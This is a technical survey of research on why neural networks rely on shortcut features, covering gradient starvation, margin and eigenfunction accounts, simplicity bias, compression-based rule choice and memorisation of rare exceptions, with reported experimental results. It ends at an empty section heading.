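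A slight change in the training data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

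If starvation is the cause, keeping the margins small should help, because the shared factor then stays large. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by penalizing the square of the network's output. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. With ordinary training, accuracy was 95% on average but only 40% on the group where the model did worst. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83% and lowered average accuracy to 92%. The training examples were the same in both cases, so the ordinary networks had left usable information about hair unlearned.

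Their test on coloured digits is harder to interpret. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images, while the digit's shape matched it in only 75% because some labels were randomly wrong. Following colour was therefore a sound use of the training data. The penalty raised accuracy from 24% to 68% when the colours were mostly reversed. But on blank coloured images, networks trained with and without the penalty followed colour equally often, so the penalised networks had learned shape in addition to colour.

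Starvation can be useful when the features a network learns first are enough to get new cases right, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that are mostly noise.

### The margin account

Starvation explains why a network learns a harder feature slowly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ask why it still relies on the shortcut after very long training, when the other feature could settle every answer. Their example has three kinds of input:

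- a stable feature that always equals the label, +1 or −1;
- a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time, multiplied by 10;
- 298 columns of random noise.

A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of about one billionth. On new inputs, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. If the shortcut matched the label as often as it did in training, overall accuracy would be about 84%, even though one column contains the answer.

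This happens because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the margins. Earlier theory showed that when a linear model can separate the classes, its weights turn towards the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The stable feature can achieve that margin alone with a weight of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, whose square is a hundredth as large, but it gets the exceptions wrong.

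The model handles the exceptions by memorising their noise. With many noise columns, each exception has a nearly unique pattern. Weights that match those patterns raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of columns, but disturb the other examples' margins only in proportion to the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution therefore depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions and there are enough noise columns and enough amplification. The memorised patterns don't help with new exceptions, which have different noise, so accuracy on those is no better than chance.

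This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than examples and neither feature is simpler in form. Both features here are single columns that a linear model can read directly. Puli and colleagues argue that accounts based on simplicity describe early training but don't explain why the better feature doesn't catch up. They add that an assumption behind one of the gradient-starvation lemmas fails in their example, although the output penalty still works there.

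They attribute its success to more equal margins. Leaving noise aside, an ordinary example has a margin of w + 10v and an exception has a margin of w − 10v, where w is the weight of the stable feature and v is the weight of the shortcut. These margins are equal only if v is zero. Puli and colleagues prove that any linear model with exactly equal margins in this setting uses only the stable feature, provided there are more examples than inputs to weigh. They designed several losses that discourage large margins, which raised worst-group accuracy from 71% to between 76% and 81% on a task that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

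### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins cannot be the whole cause. They study linear networks trained on squared error, with data that fall into clusters. Examples that fit the shortcut form the large clusters, and exceptions form the small ones. Directions that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster.

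These directions also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, the final weight of the direction towards a cluster is

p / (V + p),

where p is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variance within clusters. Take shares of 0.9 and 0.1. When V is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. When V is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the advantage almost disappears.

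The assumption of little variation within each class therefore matters. Lim and colleagues point out that Hermann and colleagues relied on it, while real images vary widely within a class. They also prove that a very strong output penalty leads a linear network to the same boundary as squared error, and that boundary can still favour the shortcut. This doesn't contradict the theorem about equal margins, because in that theorem the stable feature matches the label without any variation. When every feature is noisy, a model may be unable to make all its margins equal.

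However, a feature's eigenvalue only imperfectly predicts its final influence. Making a feature's values larger increases its eigenvalue but reduces the weight the feature needs. The clusters also differ in how common they are, so this theory explains the effect of frequency more directly than the effect of amplification.

### Easier features dominate the representation

A network can favour an easy feature internally even when it has learned a harder one perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to give two separate answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. Both answers were always correct on new inputs, so the network could not have been using one feature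 in place of the other.

The team then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in such a network the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

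Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part comes from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature, which spread its signal over several internal patterns. When the team trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted all of those patterns, the gap vanished. Features present in 10% of the examples also received less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

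The effect also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, with exceptions. Some residual networks, in which connections skip over layers, represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly reversed the bias when combined with the Adam optimiser.

A feature can be important to a network's output even if it accounts for little of the variation in the hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues altered the layer along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller change than reversing the easy answer did. But any method that predicts from overall similarity in this layer will treat two inputs as alike mainly because they share the easy feature.

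### Whether availability explains anything

Availability can help explain why models rely on some features more than others because researchers can set it independently of what models end up using. In the experiments with amplification and object size, they set a feature's availability before training and predicted whether models would rely on it more or less.

Researchers can measure how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested how accurately a linear classifier could read colour, shape and texture from networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In a separate test with binary inputs, a network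 relied more on an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a harder one with a predictivity of 0.9. The easy feature had again been more readable before training.

Other measures made in advance support the same conclusion. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that networks first learn the features with the most variance in the raw data. In its coloured digits, colour alone accounted for 25% of that variance. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) uses description length, here the number of bits a simple classifier needs to learn a feature from the model's internal activity.

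The objection has more force when researchers infer availability from a model's errors. Lim and colleagues scored labellings by how well they align with the top eigenvectors of the tangent kernel, and found higher scores for shortcuts than for correct labels in two photograph collections. But they had identified those shortcuts by inspecting the network's predictions, so this comparison cannot show that the score predicts reliance. Their test with digits is cleaner in one respect, because they chose the size of a corner patch in advance. The score rose with the size of the patch.

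No single measure of availability covers every case. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists several rival definitions but instead varies availability by changing a feature's length, since longer features are harder to learn. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Paren combined one perfectly predictive feature with five short ones that matched the label 60% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, networks fitted almost all the training labels but failed to use the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits when the weak features had four or six bits, or 14 bits when they had two.

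More data can change which feature a model uses. In another test with only two features, both architectures that Paren compared used the better feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. Transformers were more sensitive to a feature's length than simple layered networks were, and less sensitive to noise in the labels. Availability therefore depends on both the feature and the learner, and a measurement made on one architecture may not carry over to another.

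## The preference for simple rules and what an exception costs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. It helps explain why large networks generalise when they could memorise their training data, and why they make little use of a complicated feature that would determine the answer. Testing either explanation requires a measure of simplicity, and researchers use several.

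### Measures of simplicity

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best possible use of that feature. A decision boundary is the surface at which a classifier's answer changes. In the paper's example of telling white swans from bears, a single cut on colour gets most animals right but fails on polar bears, while a more complex boundary based on shape could be almost perfect.

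Frequency-based measures count slowly changing functions as simple, in line with spectral bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds up every rise and fall in the network's output along straight lines between training examples. For yes/no inputs, the counterpart is sensitivity, which is high if flipping one input often changes the answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that transformers lean towards low-sensitivity functions more than LSTMs, an older design for sequences, do. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also follows paths between data points, but fits polynomials to the network's output and uses their degree as the measure.

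Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function, and its ideal form is Kolmogorov complexity. The magnitude of a network's weights is a poor substitute. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that even a tiny weight can carry a lot of information in its digits.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias by how many directions in the input a network uses. A network has this bias if its output depends almost entirely on the input's position along a few directions, even though a second network could reach high accuracy using only the directions the first one ignores.

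Paren expects these measures to agree on most functions, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe one. On specially constructed functions they can disagree. The parity rule for 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, asks whether their sum is odd:

| Measure | Parity of 20 inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | The obvious boundary has 20 parallel pieces, one between each pair of neighbouring sums | complex |
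| Frequency or sensitivity | Flipping any one input reverses the answer | complex |
| Description length | A very short program computes it | simple |
| Projection | Position along one direction, the sum, settles the answer | simple |

Networks struggle to learn long parities, so in this case low sensitivity matches their preferences better than short description does.

### Networks that ignore every complex feature

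Shah and colleagues built datasets whose features differ in how many linear cuts it takes to separate two classes. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. In a k-slab feature, the classes alternate along k bands, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. One dataset combined a single linear feature with 49 five-slab features, and any of the 50 alone could determine the label.

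To find out which features a network used, the team replaced a feature's values with those from randomly chosen examples, which breaks its link to the label. They then measured how well the network still ranked one class above the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.50 when they replaced the linear feature, but it stayed at 1.00 when they replaced all 49 complex features at once, and the network was no less confident. The result was the same with 249 complex features. When the team removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex features from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so the earlier networks had been large enough and had enough data to learn them.

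The team repeated the test with images that placed a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In these datasets, ignoring the complex features doesn't reduce accuracy until the simple feature stops matching the label. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested a simple feature that predicted the label less accurately than the complex ones. They added noise to the linear feature so that it could classify at most 95% of examples correctly, and combined it with seven-slab features that could each classify all of them. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% accuracy on new inputs. Networks trained with the noisy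 linear feature as well reached only 94.0% to 94.9%, and randomising the slab features hardly changed their accuracy.

The extra feature thus made the networks less accurate on inputs from their own training distribution. Their training accuracy was at least 98.4%, so they had fitted most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, but this did not help them classify new ones. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem, though Shah and colleagues caution that other settings or optimisers might.

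### Evidence beyond artificial features

Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for a broader range of data, in which the features vary independently within each class. If a single threshold separates the classes on only one feature, a very wide network with one hidden layer relies on that feature alone, no matter how many others could also determine the label. They proved this for networks that learn their own features, assuming that training converges.

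They also looked for the bias in photographs. A pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and a small network with 100 hidden units learned to classify images from those numbers. They identified the few directions that mattered most to the small network's first layer, then made hybrid inputs by taking those directions from one image and all the others from a second.

| Task | Main directions | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions replaced | Accuracy with main directions replaced |
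|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits with vehicles | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

For the bird photographs, three of the 2,048 directions were enough for almost all of the network's accuracy. Networks trained without the main directions also achieved high accuracy, so the first network had ignored useful information. However, the bias was less extreme than in Shah and colleagues' artificial data. Replacing the other directions changed the size of the network's outputs by 25% to 39%, though it seldom changed the answer. The experiment doesn't identify what the main directions represent, such as plumage or background.

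In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) extended the theory to data that no straight boundary can separate, using two-layer networks with very small starting weights. Early in training, the neurons that matter cluster around a few directions, which do not depend on the number of neurons in the network. When the label depends on whether two features agree, the bias grows stronger late in training. That part of the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a certain way, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that a network taken from the middle of training may adapt better to new tasks, and tests on paired digits and photographs supported this.

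### Tasks that need complex functions

A preference for simple functions suits some tasks better than others. Teney and colleagues tested this by changing the activation function, the nonlinear function between a network's layers. Earlier work had found that the common ReLU function is an important source of this preference. The team replaced ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a new network with the current curve, then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out examples. If the learned curve did much better than ReLU, ReLU's bias had not suited the task.

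ReLU was close to the best choice for image classification. On four standard image datasets, learned activation functions improved accuracy only slightly. A search that started from ReLU ended near GeLU, a smooth variant that many networks already use.

The results were different when the same images became a regression task. Here the network had to output the class number as a quantity, which the team rounded to the nearest class. Every collection benefited from its own learned curve:

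| Images | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with learned curve |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

In regression, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions, as measured by the total rise and fall of their outputs. Classification showed no clear relation between accuracy and complexity.

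In tabular data too, a small change in the input, such as from one day of the week to the next, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which divide the data at sharp thresholds in single columns. Replacing the ReLU with a learned curve closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by dataset, and simple functions remained the best on some.

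The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as modular arithmetic. Networks using ReLU averaged 19.9% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for networks using a curve learned separately for each task and 61.5% for networks using a single curve learned on all of them. On modular addition, a learned curve made training about ten times faster and almost eliminated the delay seen in grokking.

Shortcuts were harder to remove. When both a digit and a photograph predicted the label, a ReLU network used the digit and was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function tuned for photographs made the network rely on them more, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The tuning also required held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know in advance which feature they wanted the network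 to use.

These experiments used small, fully connected networks, so they do not establish how much a different activation function would help a large modern model. They do show that the best bias varies by task, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. In regression, the curve learned on CIFAR-10 lowered average accuracy across the four image collections by 3.5 points compared with ReLU. Complexity also explains only part of the result, because on house numbers, accuracy varied with the activation function even among networks whose functions were equally complex.

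### When a better rule is worth its cost

The amount of training data also affects which rule a learner should prefer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect by treating learning as compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a model, then uses it to encode the labels. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. That is 0 bits if the model is certain of the correct label, 1 bit if p is one half, and 4 bits if p is one sixteenth.

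Let L be the number of bits needed to describe the model. For N random training examples, the expected total is

L + N × (H + D).

H is the average number of bits per label that even a perfect model needs, because the input does not fully determine the label. D is the average number of extra bits per label that this model needs because its predictions are imperfect. H is the same for every model, so an ideal compressor uses the model with the smallest L + N × D.

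Take a simple rule with costs L₁ and D₁, and a complex but more accurate rule with costs L₂ and D₂. The complex rule gives the shorter total when L₂ + N × D₂ < L₁ + N × D₁, which rearranges to

N > (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

The ideal compressor therefore switches from the simpler rule to the more complex one when the number of examples, N, equals the extra bits needed to describe the complex rule divided by the bits it saves per example. As N grows, the accuracy of a model's predictions comes to matter more than the length of its description.

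Marty and colleagues apply this to a robust rule, one that uses only features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. In their Scenario A, the robust rule competes with a simpler but less accurate shortcut, such as classifying a bird by its background, and more data favours the robust rule. In Scenario B, it competes with a more complex rule that also infers which environment an input comes from and uses that information. The complex rule predicts the training data better but may fail in a new environment, and more data favours it over the robust rule.

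Together, the scenarios give a window of dataset sizes in which the robust rule wins. The costs in this example are invented:

| Rule | Model cost L | Extra bits per label D | Total at N = 1,000 | Total at N = 10,000 | Total at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.8 | **900** | 8,100 | 80,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,100 | 0.3 | 1,400 | **4,100** | 31,100 |
| Environment-dependent rule | 11,100 | 0 | 11,100 | 11,100 | **11,100** |

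The robust rule is preferred from N = 1,000/0.5 = 2,000 to N = 10,000/0.3, or about 33,000. If the environment-dependent rule had a short enough description, the robust rule would not be preferred at any N.

### The test with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of Colored MNIST, in which networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one environment, red meant "at least 5" and green meant "less than 5", and in the other the colours were reversed.

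In Scenario A, 75% of the images came from the first environment. Colour therefore predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. A rule based on colour needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label, and one based on shape needs none. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, the preference would switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples.

In Scenario B, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and random errors in the labels limited the shape rule to 85% accuracy. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, and each environment had its own set of 50 watermark patterns. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour.

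To estimate the description length of a rule, the team trained new networks on increasingly large datasets in which only the relevant feature predicted the label. They added up how much worse these networks predicted new labels than the final network did. By this measure, a rule that networks learn from few examples has a short description. To find where a network actually switched features, they shuffled each feature across test images and compared the resulting drops in accuracy.

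The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all tested configurations. Making colour less reliable caused an earlier switch to shape, and adding watermark patterns delayed the switch away from shape. In Scenario B, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, consistent with the predicted window.

The model costs came from training networks of the same kind, so the theory does not explain why those networks learn colour more easily than shape. It does predict which feature a network will use when several are present, based on measurements of each feature alone. The model cost is therefore a useful measure of a feature's availability in advance, but measuring it takes a lot of computation because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch. The team tested only small networks on simple images.

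### What a rare exception costs

The same formula shows why rare exceptions are hard to learn. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from Marty and colleagues.

Suppose a simple rule is right except on one kind of input, which occurs with frequency q. Learning the exception adds L bits to the model and saves b bits each time the exception occurs. The average saving per training example is then qb, so learning the exception pays only when

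N > L / (qb).

Suppose L is 2,000 bits and b is 4 bits, roughly the saving when a model's probability for the correct label rises from 1/16 to almost 1.

| Frequency of the exception | Training examples needed | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 5 million | 500 |

The number of exceptions needed to replace the simple rule is always L/b, or 500 here. With fewer exceptions, an ideal compressor keeps the simple rule and leaves the errors in place, even though the exceptions come from the training distribution.

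The threshold falls if the exception has a shorter description. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description, because a pretrained model already contains some of the structure that a complex rule needs. A larger b also lowers the threshold, so learning an exception benefits a model more when it is confidently wrong about the exception than when it is merely unsure.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a related threshold for facts in a larger training mixture. Learning changes abruptly with the facts' share of the mixture and with model size, and the threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. The expression L/(qb) does not include model size, and it assumes that the learner can represent any rule that saves more bits than it takes to describe.

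### Networks as imperfect compressors

Trained networks only approximate an ideal compressor. When an ideal compressor that chooses between separate rules switches to a new rule, it drops the old one entirely. Marty and colleagues found that networks instead shift gradually and use both features near the switching point. Networks can also memorise individual exceptions instead of learning a rule that covers them, as they did in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the noisy feature.

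Training can also miss a much shorter description that the network is able to represent. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective for transformers that measures the description length of both the model and the labels. They tested it on parity, including on sequences longer than those in training. With weights set by hand, the model had a description length of about 870 bits and classified all the longer sequences correctly. The objective strongly favoured this solution, but training from random weights did not find it. Training instead produced a model with a description length of 2.8 million bits, which classified every training sequence correctly but only 60.4% of the longer ones, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training.

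For an ideal compressor, more data strengthens the case for a complex rule that is always right, but a transformer with a fixed number of training steps can do worse with more data. Paren trained transformers on an 18-bit parity feature that fully determined the label. After 10,000 steps, test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 training examples but 50.1% with 80,000, because the network had not fit even its training data. With 100,000 steps on the larger dataset, test accuracy reached 100%.

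More training may not be enough when the inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers' preference for low-sensitivity functions makes them fundamentally less able to learn some yes/no rules from noisy inputs, even when a model biased toward more sensitive functions could in principle learn them.

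## Why a learner can fail on inputs from its own training distribution

A model with a low test error can still fail consistently on one kind of input from its own training distribution. The argument has five steps:

1. Several rules fit the training data almost equally well.
2. Which of them a network learns depends largely on how available the features are and how simple the rule is.
3. On some inputs from the same source, the correct answer depends on a feature that the learned rule weighs lightly.
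4. These inputs are so rare that the average loss barely registers them.
5. The model's errors therefore concentrate on them.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and an easy cue agrees with the correct one on 95% of inputs. A rule that uses only the cue scores 95% overall but 0% on the other 5% of inputs. A second rule uses the feature that determines the correct label, but detects it incorrectly 6% of the time. It scores 94% whether or not the cue is right, so choosing by average accuracy favours the cue-only rule.

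### Equal losses and different rules

Models with the lowest possible test loss can still behave differently from one another on some prompts. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings follow two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. One transformer had ordinary training, and two others also received helpful or misleading extra examples. All three reached the same minimal test loss, but they behaved very differently on prompts that already broke the second rule. The ordinary one still made the counts match 43.7% of the time.

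Such prompts never occur in the source, so they are not in-distribution inputs. For prompts that are possible but very rare, Reizinger and colleagues proved that, on one class of artificial text, a model's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the minimum even though the model gives wrong answers to long prompts containing worked examples. They copy a perfect model but swap its two most probable answers to a few of these prompts, which are so improbable that the swap barely raises the expected loss. The proof shows only that such models exist. Whether training produces one depends on the inductive bias, and the experiments with amplified features, object size and slabs support this second step of the argument.

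The fourth step depends on how rare the exceptions are. If the cue is wrong on 5% of inputs, a model that always gives the cue's label a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits, and learning the decisive feature would eliminate all of it. If the cue is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs and the model gives its label a probability of 99.9%, the avoidable loss is 0.011 bits.

Exceptions also influence training out of proportion to their number. When the model gives the cue's label a probability of 95%, each exception pulls on the weights 19 times as hard as an ordinary example. Exceptions make up 5% of the examples, so they supply half of the total pull. Training therefore pushes the network to fit them, though not necessarily by using the decisive feature.

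### Three ways to discount a feature

A model may never extract the decisive feature, may extract it without using it, or may use it but give other features more weight on the input it gets wrong. Researchers can help tell these cases apart by testing whether a simple classifier can read the feature from the network's internal activity, and by altering that activity to see whether the output changes.

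| Case | Readable from internal activity | Effect of altering the feature's internal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Never extracted | no | no signal to alter |
| Extracted but unused | yes | output stays the same |
| Used but outweighed | yes | output changes, but too little to correct the answer |

The kernel that learned 0.8s + 0.2c used c but gave s more weight, so reversing c lowered its output from 1 to 0.6 without changing its answer.

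Some experiments cannot show whether a network failed to extract a feature or extracted it without using it. Shah and colleagues scrambled the complex features in the input and found that their networks' accuracy did not change, which is consistent with either explanation. Extraction is also a matter of degree, since a classifier can predict colour and shape to some extent even from the activations of an untrained network.

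### Other causes of similar errors

Discounting a feature causes errors even without a distribution shift, although a shift can make them more frequent. For example, a model that misjudges mangoes that are ripe but still green will misjudge them both before and after the stall changes its supplier.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that alters a model's answer but not the correct one. People usually find such perturbations by searching against a particular model. Discounting a feature causes the opposite fault, in which the model's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. A minimal pair, two inputs that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer, can expose this fault. The training distribution already contains inputs on which such a model fails, so nobody has to search for them.

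A model that has discounted a decisive feature can make mistakes even when the input determines the answer and people who attend to that feature can agree on it. These mistakes differ from those caused by ambiguous labels, which even a perfect model makes because the input does not determine the answer.

### What makes "in-distribution" testable

A critic may object that people decide which inputs are "in-distribution" only after they see the errors. If a model's defenders can call every failure out-of-distribution, no evidence could show that the model fails on its own distribution. The critic may make a similar complaint about the 0% in the earlier arithmetic, since any model with 95% accuracy scores 0% on the 5% of inputs it gets wrong.

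To decide whether an error is in-distribution, we need to fix the source of the inputs in advance, and the right source depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of predictions from tables of data, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who work with the same record of transactions. Alice looks for frauds among past transactions, so she should test her model on a random sample of the record. Bob wants to stop new frauds as they happen, so he should test his on transactions later than any in its training data. If he used a random sample, he would overestimate a model that exploits patterns tied to a particular period. An error caused by a new type of fraud could be in-distribution for Alice but a result of distribution shift for Bob.

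The same reasoning applies to groups. If a model must work in new hospitals, the test set should consist of hospitals held out entirely from training. On two datasets with such groups, random splits drastically distorted both the performance estimates and the ranking of models.

To show that a model fails on a kind of in-distribution input, an evaluator has to name the source of the training data, hold back a random sample from it, and define the kind by a property of the input instead of by the model's errors. The sample must also be large, because a kind that makes up one input in a thousand will appear only about 10 times in 10,000 test inputs.

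### Memorised exceptions

Large networks often fit every training example, including those on which the cue is wrong, so they do not rely on the cue alone. The third step can still hold, because a network can fit these exceptions by memorising incidental details that do not help with new exceptions, such as the noise columns in Puli and colleagues' example.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines memorisation in a measurable way. A training example's memorisation score is the probability that a network trained on it labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. Researchers can estimate the score by training a network many times with the example in the training set and many times without it. A high score means that the network did not learn the correct label from the rest of the data.

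Feldman also explains why memorising can reduce error. Suppose each class consists of many kinds of input, a few common and most rare, and the learner can only guess the label of a kind it has never seen. When a kind appears once in n training examples, the learner cannot determine whether it makes up about 1/n of the source, which is enough to matter, or far less. Each such example that the learner fails to fit raises its expected error by the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once.

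Feldman works out a case with n = 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that a learner does not fit adds about 0.47/n to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

Memorising one example helps with others of its kind only if the model's answers to them are linked, a condition Feldman calls coupling. For a model that interpolates, this means treating the new input as similar to the memorised one. If the decisive feature has little effect on that similarity, memorising one exception helps little with another that shares only that feature.

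Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated how much image classifiers memorise individual training images. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those that had seen a given image with those that had not. About 32% of ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen images.

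The same comparison shows how much each training image affects accuracy on each test image. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of the 888 depended on just one training image.

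Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.4 of those points. Nearly all the benefit of memorisation therefore came from those 888 images.

Influences above 40 percentage points almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same set. But over 80% of influences were smaller, and most of those pairs looked very similar without coming from the same set. Memorisation therefore appears to help with more than near-copies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that it can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

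The importance of memorisation also varies with the data. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 influential pairs among handwritten digits, which have less variety and more examples per class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that the theoretical case for memorisation may not apply to more typical datasets.

The third step needs a small change because a large network uses both its favoured rule and the exceptions it has memorised. It is most likely to fail on a new exception that resembles none of them.

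### Whether the cue is the best bet

Another objection is that these errors, though real, do not reveal a fault. When the data contain few exceptions, following the cue may be the best policy available. The threshold for learning a rare exception, L/(qb), supports this view. So does Feldman's example, in which even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, with all its mistakes on kinds missing from the training set.

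The objection is correct about some errors, and the argument allows for those errors to be reasonable. But Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues (2024) found in *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* that reducing the simplicity bias of ordinary training improves accuracy on new inputs from the same source. This should not happen if ordinary training already made the best use of the data.

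Their theory concerns artificial data in which a slow-to-learn feature is always present and a faster one is sometimes missing. When the fast feature is missing, only the slow one can settle the answer. They prove that a small convolutional network at first learns only the fast feature. They argue that networks often overfit the features they learn late, and so fail to learn them in a form that generalises. Their remedy for real images has four steps:

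1. Train a network briefly, for example for about 8 of the usual 200 passes through CIFAR-10.
2. Split each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
3. Duplicate the images in the cluster with the higher average loss, which is about 30% of CIFAR-10.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged set.

This method lowered the test error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5.07% to 4.79%. Duplicating randomly chosen images worked much less well, so longer training does not explain the gain. The method also helped networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that learns fast and slow features more evenly than gradient descent does. Their error fell from 4.23% to 4.04%, or from 4.06% to 3.49% when the training images were also randomly altered more strongly.

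With the standard optimiser, the method removed only about one error in eighteen. The duplicated images often showed small or partly visible objects, so they may have been hard partly because they were ambiguous. But the method used the same set of images and reduced errors on the original distribution, so ordinary training had not produced the most accurate model possible from those images.

### Unequal accuracy on balanced groups

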